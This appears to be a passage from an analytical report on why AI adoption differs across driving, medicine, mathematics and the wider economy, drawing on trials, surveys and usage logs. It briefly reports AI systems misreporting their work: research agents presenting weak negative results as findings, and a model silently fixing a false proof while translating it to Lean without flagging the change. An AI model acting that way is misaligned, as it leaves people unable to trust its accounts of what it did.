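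Driving includes some tasks that tolerate error. A car that stops in front of a confusing road closure can often wait for advice, so the error only causes a delay, but a car that misjudges a gap in fast traffic has no time to wait. Waymo can pass the tasks that tolerate error to people while the car handles the rest. Its crash record therefore reflects a combination of software, sensors and remote staff, and we can't attribute all of its reliability to the AI.

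### Which account fits the contrast?

Whether coding or driving leads in AI adoption depends on what we count. Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in 2020, two years before GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model. But AI does a far larger share of the work in coding than in driving.

A single-index model that allows any threshold for each sector can fit both facts. A model that ranks tasks by length alone makes more definite predictions:

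| Observation | Length-only model | Two-dimensional account | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public driverless rides came before AI coding assistants | Predicts this | Fits only if driving systems gained reliability first | Work on specialised driving systems since 2009 |
| AI does a larger share of coding than of driving | Predicts the opposite | Predicts this | Cost of vehicles, permits, expansion city by city |
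| Supervised driving is more widespread than driverless | No prediction | Predicts this | Cheaper sensors, fewer permits |
| Driverless cars remain rare despite low crash rates | No prediction | Fits only if people demand much more of machines than of drivers | Cost of vehicles, permits, weak demand |

The first two rows compare different kinds of AI. Most driving systems are not the language models that general capability indices score. A Waymo taxi can't write billing software and a coding agent can't drive a taxi, so no single index can rank both systems correctly on both tasks. A chess program and a translation program would also swap ranks between their tasks, so the swap doesn't show that length and reliability are the capabilities that differ.

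Driving would be better evidence if researchers could compare several systems that share a base model but differ in length capability and reliability. Waymo's record and the Tesla series discussed earlier each cover only one specialised system.

Coding and driving also differ in the hardware they need. A company can give a new coding agent to every programmer on the same day, but a taxi operator has to buy, equip and maintain each car. Even if coding and driving required the same capabilities and AI became ready for both at once, we would expect it to spread faster in coding.

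Low error tolerance probably explains the eleven years Waymo took to launch its first public driverless service better than it explains the pace of expansion since. In those years, the company had to build a car that could drive safely without a human and gather enough evidence to trust it. Now that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the same streets, fleet size, operating costs and permission to enter new areas may limit growth more than reliability does. Freeways could be an exception, since neither comparison with human drivers gives separate results for them.

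## Deployment records in medicine and science

A hospital can use AI to write up consultations, look for tumours in scans and renew prescriptions. These tasks tolerate very different amounts of error, but the same managers and lawyers may oversee all three. A scientist can use AI to find old papers, where a wrong answer wastes a few minutes, or to choose a drug candidate, where a wrong answer may take years to show up in a clinical trial. Comparing tasks within medicine or science therefore removes some of the differences in hardware and institutions that separate coding from driving.

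### Writing doctors' notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The task is short, and errors are fairly tolerable because the doctor can correct the draft before anyone relies on it. An overlooked mistake, such as a wrong dose, could still harm the patient.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two competing AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to no scribe. They found that Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Both products did the same error-tolerant job under the same rules, so neither error tolerance nor regulation would explain a difference between them. UCLA Health cautions in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce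 documentation time* that the trial was short and took place at a single academic centre.

2 Minute Medicine describes a second randomised trial, in which 66 health-care providers started using a scribe in three waves over 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* appears to cover the same trial and reports a saving of 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. Providers also felt less exhausted by work.

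A larger, non-randomized study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who didn't. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that took part, calls the time savings modest, and RheumNow reports that users saw about half an extra patient a week. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, doubts that such small savings can explain the large drops in burnout reported in earlier studies. Some of those earlier figures came from pilot surveys that few users answered, and users who liked the scribes may have been more likely to reply. Mass General Brigham says the response rate was 22% among its own pilot users after 84 days and 11% among Emory Healthcare's after 60.

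Clinicians have adopted AI tools that draft notes, even though the tools save them little time. One reason may be the low risk, since a doctor can quickly fix a bad draft. Another may be payment, since AI-drafted notes came with more accurate diagnosis codes for billing in the trial that Consultant360 describes, and hospitals have a financial reason to want those.

### Reading mammograms

Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is also a short task, but errors are harder to catch because a missed tumour may go unnoticed until it has grown. In Sweden, two radiologists read each scan as a standard safeguard.

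*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) tested whether AI could identify the scans for which a second reading matters. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening or to screening with AI, which scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

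The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. Gommers and colleagues showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, which was their aim. The 12% reduction in the headlines is much less certain, because with so few cases the true effect could range from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more.

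AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post, about what we would expect if nine in ten scans needed one reader instead of two. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers, with no rise in false positives. Without AI, screening caught 73.8% of the cancers that appeared in the trial, according to epocrates. These figures imply that AI support helped radiologists find about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed between rounds. Doctors would presumably have found some of the other 65 or so later, and some might never have caused harm.

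Every scan in the trial still had at least one human reader, so the results don't show that AI can screen women alone. MASAI needed over 100,000 women and two years of follow-up because the errors it measured are rare and slow to appear, while the scribe trials needed a few hundred clinicians and a few months. As with driverless cars, needing this much evidence would delay adoption even if the AI were reliable from the start.

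### The regulator's list of AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, counts 1,614 entries in the update of September 4, 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. About 76% of those 1,451 were for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* quotes a study that found few devices in many specialties with large numbers of patients.

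Radiology seems to contradict the prediction that AI spreads first where errors do little harm. A missed tumour or bleed can kill, yet radiology has about three times as many authorised AI devices as all other specialties combined. A model that ranks tasks by length alone predicts this better, since reading a scan takes a radiologist only minutes.

However, the list covers only products that need the FDA's authorisation. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), none of them used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. Clinics use scribes, but these are generative AI and so don't appear on the list. The count therefore leaves out one of the main error-tolerant uses of AI in medicine.

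The list also doesn't show how much devices are used, because a device that no hospital has bought counts as much as one that thousands of doctors rely on. The approval rules may favour radiology too. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list came through the 510(k) route, which is for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Equivalence is easier to show in a field that already has hundreds of devices.

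Much of this software is clinical decision support, which flags a finding or suggests a diagnosis and leaves the decision to a clinician. One exception on the list is LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. People it flags then see an eye specialist, so a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case may go untreated until the next check.

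Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, judged that AI in health care mostly operated at the lower levels of their capability scale, but saw some progress towards sustained autonomous operation in transportation. Mistakes can kill in both sectors, so low error tolerance alone doesn't explain why autonomy came further in transportation.

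### Renewing prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The system, from the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, and doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

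The pilot's rules make the task much more tolerant of error than prescribing in general. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the system can only renew drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. A person has therefore already made the hardest decision, and a mistaken renewal runs out within three months. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) adds that the system can't renew high-risk medicines and passes uncertain cases to clinicians.

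Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. Those renewals were not necessarily dangerous. However, the doctors work with Doctronic and may have been lenient. The state has begun an independent review.

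Doctors were still checking the system's work when these results came out, so the results don't show how it performs alone. Also, 250 patients are too few to establish the reliability that medicine normally requires. If none of them was seriously harmed, we could be 95% confident only that the system seriously harms fewer than about 1.2% of patients.

### Payment, liability and records

Utah started with low-risk renewals, as the two-dimensional account predicts. But the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Without that promise, Doctronic might not have offered even the safest renewals. Because the pilot combined a low-risk task with legal protection, it can't show which mattered more.

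Access to records is a separate obstacle. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing electronic health record, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. Even a highly capable system may renew the wrong drug if it can't see a new diagnosis from another clinic. If Utah required access, compatibility with hospital software could determine which patients get the service.

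These explanations are hard to separate for the other medical uses as well. Scribes have four features that favour early adoption. Their task tolerates some error, they need no FDA authorisation as a device, the doctor remains responsible for the note, and they may improve billing. AI that reads scans does a task that tolerates less error, and it needs authorisation, but it saves expensive specialist time.

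A better comparison will be possible when Utah's doctors stop reviewing each renewal. If the model, the drugs and the legal protection stay the same, any rise in harmful renewals would probably come from removing that review.

### Quick checks and slow trials in science

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, corrected him. Bloom lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

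Whether a scientific task tolerates error depends on how people use the result. GPT-5's answers were useful as a literature search, and Bloom could check them by reading the papers, but they were worthless as evidence of ten new proofs.

Predicting a protein's structure is closer to literature search than to a medical decision, because mistakes are easier to recover from. If a system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gets a shape wrong, a laboratory may waste an experiment, but it can try something else. A new drug can cause patients lasting harm through serious side effects, and only a clinical trial can show that it is safe and effective in people.

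Drug approvals would lag behind AI's use in laboratories even if AI designed excellent drugs. If AI cut the search for a promising molecule from four years to one, but trials still took eight, total development time would fall only from twelve years to nine. A shortage of approved AI-designed drugs would therefore be weak evidence that AI is unreliable. Passing an early safety trial, however, does not show that a molecule works.

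### Two attempts at AI research

AI research needs no clinical trial, and most of its experiments run on a computer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power and access to the web. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission:

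| Criterion | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores meant clear rejection. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

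The agents also had other AI tools review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance, and the reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research, so detecting the errors achieved little.

Low error tolerance is an unlikely explanation for these failures, because a bad experiment harmed nobody and the agents had the time and money to start again. The results fit a limit on length capability better, since the agents handled individual pieces of engineering but not the whole project. The results also fit a single index on which research judgement requires a higher score than engineering.

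Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the attempts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Ordinary peer review may not have been a better test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

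### Mathematics with a proof checker

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present formal checking as a remedy for the unreliability of language models.

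The formula for required reliability shows how much such a check could help. Suppose a proof has 2,000 steps, and its author accepts a 5% chance of a mistake. Without checks, the system must get each step right 99.997% of the time. If Lean rejects every wrong step and the system can attempt each step ten times, a 65% success rate per attempt is enough, provided the attempts are independent.

In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI's next major release of proofs, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean version of every argument. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math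 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the release had a Lean version. The release resembles an experiment because the same model produced checked and unchecked results in the same discipline, without patients or permits to complicate the comparison.

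Nobody chose at random which proofs to formalise, so comparing checked and unchecked results is not a clean experiment. Lean's shared library covers some areas of mathematics better than others, and simpler proofs are probably easier to translate. Checked results might therefore contain fewer errors even if the checking had caught none. To measure the effect of checking, experts would have to examine a random sample of both checked and unchecked results.

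Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that the company's own audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this isn't an error rate because it includes only errors that were found quickly.

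A single sign error invalidated three manuscripts because two of them relied on a construction in the third. Some of the remaining results also depend on each other. Leech and colleagues point out that a claimed answer to a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be only a 73% chance that all three were right.

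### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks the formal proof, which may differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model corrected the error without flagging the change and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean version passed might have thought the original proof was sound.

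They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most prominent result, its September 2026 solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so it proves something weaker. Hansen still believes the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

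A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem can therefore rely on Lean more than one who wants to learn the method from the paper. Even the first mathematician has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but this can take far less work than checking the proof. Leech and colleagues describe a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, whose paper is 199 pages long but whose formal statement is nine lines.

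A successful check also applies to a particular version of the software. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes moving several collections of proofs to one common version of Lean and its library. The reported losses were 67% of the solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (a school competition) and 222 of 4,898 theorems in a project written by people. A proof that stops working after an update isn't necessarily wrong, but someone has to repair it before others can build on it.

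### Which proofs mathematicians accept

If checks help people adopt AI's work, mathematicians should accept formalised results sooner than others. Two prominent cases fit this prediction. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on November 10. They had checked that the Lean version matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

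By contrast, the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, was still unverified in late November, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. It had been waiting for seven weeks, whereas the Yang-Mills proof gained acceptance in 15 days. But OpenAI had convened a committee to judge the Yang-Mills proof, and that attention could explain the difference as well as Lean could.

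Human attention also limits how quickly the other results can spread. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was fairly confident in a formalised proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in his field, but he observed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the new proofs.

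Two computer scientists noticed that another OpenAI preprint, from November, appeared to solve a different problem that had been open since the early 1970s. The apparent solution was one step in a long argument, and OpenAI hadn't announced it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says that nobody has fully checked this step in Lean or by peer review.

Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures matter for comparing mathematics with AI research. Judged only by its successes, a system that solves decades-old problems seems far better than agents that can't write one acceptable conference paper. A model based on task length alone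 would not predict that apparent lead.

But the 372 published problems are only about 9% of the 4,000 that OpenAI tried. With the same 9% chance of succeeding on each question, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would have failed at both about 82% of the time. The systems also differed, so the two results don't establish that AI is better at mathematics than at AI research. Lean can't explain all of the success in mathematics either, because more than half of the published results had no complete Lean version.

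The low success rate did little to reduce the value of the release, because OpenAI could discard about 3,600 failed attempts and lose only some computing time. A prescribing system that was right 9% of the time would be useless.

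## Surveys and usage logs across the whole economy

Studies of one company or profession can show why AI spreads slowly there, but they can't show whether it spreads through the economy in the order either account predicts. Business surveys and AI developers' usage logs cover many more kinds of work, though in much less detail.

### Which industries use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Since November 2025, the main question about AI has been whether the business used it in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 25.0% of employers had done so in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. The rates differ widely between industries:

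| Industry | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | May 2026 |
| Professional services | 34% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | Late October 2026 |
| Retail | About 14% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Transportation | 8% | Winter 2025–26 |

The May figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the winter figures from NC Commerce, North Carolina's commerce department. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* puts health care at roughly 20% in the Census Bureau's April supplement, so some of health care's lead over manufacturing in the table reflects the later date. Poets&Quants for Undergrads gives what seem to be later figures of 43.7% for information and 37.6% for professional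 services, which would not change the order.

Error tolerance alone doesn't explain this order well. Finance and health care, where mistakes can ruin or kill people, are at or above the national average, while retail, where most mistakes do little harm, is well below it. Task length doesn't obviously explain it better, since much of a shop assistant's work is short tasks. The clearest division is between desk work and physical work such as stacking shelves, which a language model can't do however short the task or harmless the mistakes.

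An industry's rate also mixes very different tasks. A haulage company counts as an AI user if it drafts emails with a chatbot, so the 8% for transportation is almost no evidence of how much the industry uses self-driving. The health care figure includes social assistance such as child care, and Kent Applied notes that nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

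*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). A hospital that uses AI only for its newsletter counts as an adopter, just like one that uses it to read scans. The popularity of marketing fits the two-dimensional account, because a dull advertisement does little harm. But advertisements are also quick to write, so a model based only on task length makes the same prediction.

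A firm with more functions has more chances to answer yes when a survey asks whether it uses AI in "any" function. If a firm has an independent 3% chance of using AI in each function, its chance of answering yes is 9% if it has three functions and 37% if it has fifteen. This may be one reason why the rate in October 2026 was about 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than 50.

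### How the question changes the answer

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about using AI in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question. In Willison's comparison of firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader question by February 2026. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording, so a forecaster who joined the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

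Using results from the old wording, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that adoption had stalled, and estimated it at 11% after weighting firms by employment. With the same weighting, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32% under the new wording that winter.

The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The national rate fell only slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%. Health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but a swing of that size had occurred in February without a wording change.

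Surveys of other people give very different totals. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published. The survey found that 78% of firms in the United States used AI, as did 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89% of firms reported that it had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. This was not an official survey, and national totals can't show whether industries in those countries adopted AI in the same order.

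How often people use AI matters as much as whether they use it. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a Gallup survey in which nearly half of US workers used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 12% used it daily. The Census Bureau's yes-or-no question can't distinguish occasional help from work a firm would struggle to do without AI.

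Low response rates add another uncertainty. About 117,000 businesses answered the latest AI supplement, a response rate of around 10%, according to a presentation to the National Academies. If AI users were twice as likely to respond as other firms, a true adoption rate of 10% would appear as 18%. This would distort the order of industries only if the bias were stronger in some industries than in others. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) supports the top of the order, since workers' own reports also show the most use in finance and professional services.

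To be useful for predicting AI adoption a few months ahead, a capability index would have to predict it better than firms' own expectations do. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expected AI use with actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

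### Task length and success in everyday use

Developers' logs show what people ask AI to do. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million exchanges through its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the conversations and nearly half of the API exchanges. Fixing software errors alone accounted for 6% of the conversations and 10% of the API exchanges.

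These shares describe Anthropic's customers, and people may use OpenAI's or Microsoft's products for different work. The mix also changes quickly. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai had fallen from 24% to 19% of conversations in three months, partly because programmers were moving to other Anthropic products.

Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the AI had succeeded:

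| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person working alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

Claude did longer tasks on Claude.ai than through the API and still succeeded more often. Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a task into smaller steps and lets users correct mistakes along the way, which is how retries work in the two-dimensional account. But the API data contain only single exchanges, so Anthropic could not see whether a customer fixed a failure in the next request.

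In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks shorter than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If those groups average half an hour and six hours, each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by about 16%, compared with about 45% in METR's earlier tests. A constant rate of fatal errors would also fit these data poorly, because a rate that gives 50% success at 3.5 hours would give 91% at half an hour and 30% at six hours.

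Task length therefore seems to matter less in everyday use than in controlled tests, but the flatter slope has other possible causes. METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, whereas users choose their own and may avoid long ones they expect the AI to fail. Errors in Claude's time estimates would also flatten the slope, because some of the "long" tasks would really be short.

Success also varies with the user's experience. Anthropic's March report compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, and still 3 to 4 points more often on similar tasks. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who found it useless may have stopped using it.

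Like most benchmark scores, these success rates don't measure how much harm a failure does. Anthropic combined success rates with the time workers spend on each task to estimate how much of a job Claude can do. Radiology scored higher on this measure than on a simple count of tasks, because Claude appeared to succeed at interpreting images and writing reports, which take up much of a radiologist's time. But Claude judged its own success, and it may not notice when it has missed a tumour.

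The amount of freedom people give an AI comes closer to measuring reliance. Anthropic (2026) rated this freedom from 1 to 5 in its June report. Users left Claude few decisions in translations and calculations, and many in apps, websites and games. But the scale measures how many choices a task leaves open, so a translated poem and a translated drug label could get the same low rating.

The June report also found that people gave Claude more freedom in the coding agent Claude Code than in Anthropic's other products. Even among conversations that used Sonnet models, the difference was 0.26 points. Claude Code may have different users, or its tools may make it easier to hand over whole tasks. A measure of the underlying model alone would not capture this difference.

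People who hand over more work may also check less of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. However, Anthropic is an extreme case and was studying itself.

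### How well exposure scores predict use

An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do. Most start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They give each occupation a single score, much as a single-index model gives each task a single threshold.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compared several exposure measures with the share of workers who reported using generative AI in 141 occupations. That share averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%. Exposure to the machine learning that preceded generative AI did not explain who uses the new tools. The increase in exposure since then predicted use better than the level of exposure did.

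One fixed ranking of occupations therefore can't cover both generations of AI, just as no single index can cover both driving software and coding agents. Testing a prediction based on language models alone is fairer, and in that case exposure predicts use.

An index that had a correlation of 0.7 with AI use would account for only about half of the variation in use between occupations. Some of the rest would be sampling error. In an occupation with 20 respondents and 45% use, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so even an index that predicted true use perfectly would not match the survey figures exactly.

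Exposure scores may also measure computer work in general. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested an index of generative-AI exposure on 5,762 workers. Exposure predicted the use of all three kinds of worker-facing software in the survey, most strongly information-sharing tools, but not the use of automated machinery. The paper cites an argument by Lambert and Schindler that such indices don't separate susceptibility to AI from susceptibility to other software and remote work. If they are right, an index can predict AI use well by identifying people who work at computers, without capturing which of their tasks AI can do.

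The design of an index also affects which occupations appear most exposed to AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) had seven language models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs, with and without extra information about workplaces and bottlenecks, then calibrated some versions to observed use of Claude. Adding the information and calibrating the scores both shifted exposure towards better-paid occupations, and calibration had the larger effect. A calibrated index should predict Claude use better, but partly because data on Claude use helped determine its scores.

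Workers' estimates agree somewhat with the exposure indices. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report, and those in occupations with higher exposure scores said AI could do more of their work. People in high-exposure and low-exposure jobs expected roughly the same increase in what AI could do over the next year. We would expect this if a single rising capability let AI do more of every job at a similar pace, but these are predictions, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers.

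In the model by Koren and colleagues, workers in the same occupation can benefit differently from the same tool, which is another reason an exposure index can mispredict adoption.

### Adding the cost of error

O*NET also has ratings that could help test the two-dimensional account. Workers rate how serious a mistake would be if they couldn't easily correct it, and how important it is to be exact. No study appears to have added these ratings to an exposure index to see whether they improve predictions of actual AI use.

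Researchers could start with this equation for each occupation:

log-odds of AI use = q − a × L − b × R + controls

Here q is AI capability, L is the typical length of the occupation's tasks, and R is its error rating. The controls would include an exposure score, computer use, wages, firm size and licensing rules. If b were clearly above zero, occupations where mistakes are more serious would be using AI less than their other features predict. That would be evidence against a model based only on exposure or task length, but a single-index model could still include R in its thresholds.

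A stronger test would fit the equation to several AI systems. As in the rank test for sectors, a single index requires the ratio of a to b to be the same for every system. Suppose b is 1 for two systems, but a is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Long tasks are then less of a disadvantage for the second system than for the first, while costly mistakes are an equal disadvantage for both, which a single index can't explain. Regulation that affects both systems equally couldn't easily explain it either, though differences between the two companies' customers could.

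This test would underestimate b if the people or models that rated exposure already considered how serious mistakes would be, because the exposure score would then include part of that effect. The version of the score in *Who Counts as Exposed?* without extra context or calibration would be safer.

The O*NET ratings measure how serious an uncorrected mistake would be, but not how often someone can correct it. A programmer and a surgeon might both give a high rating, even though the programmer can usually restore an earlier version. Researchers would need separate ratings of how easily people can notice and undo mistakes.

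The ratings also apply to whole occupations. If nurses use AI for letters but never for doses, a survey records them as AI users in a job where mistakes are serious. The estimate of b could then be close to zero even though error tolerance determined which tasks the nurses gave to AI. Rating each task separately would avoid this problem, and conversations in usage logs are already sorted by O*NET task.

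A study of 141 occupations would have a good chance of detecting the effect only if the error ratings explained at least about 6% of the variation in AI use that the other variables left unexplained. Task-level data would provide thousands of comparisons, but the study should then measure how much work people hand over without checking, since people can use AI for a dangerous task and still verify every answer.

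## Investment, price and product-release records of AI developers

The race reversal is a prediction about what developers choose to build, whereas surveys and usage logs show what customers do with AI. Developers rarely publish budgets for individual projects, so researchers have to infer their priorities from company accounts, release dates, prices and market shares.

### A race with short leads

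The race between AI developers looks close on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

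In Aghion and colleagues' one-dimensional model, firms invest the most when they are evenly matched, so short leads and heavy spending fit the model well. That pattern would also fit a race in which every developer was improving two capabilities at once.

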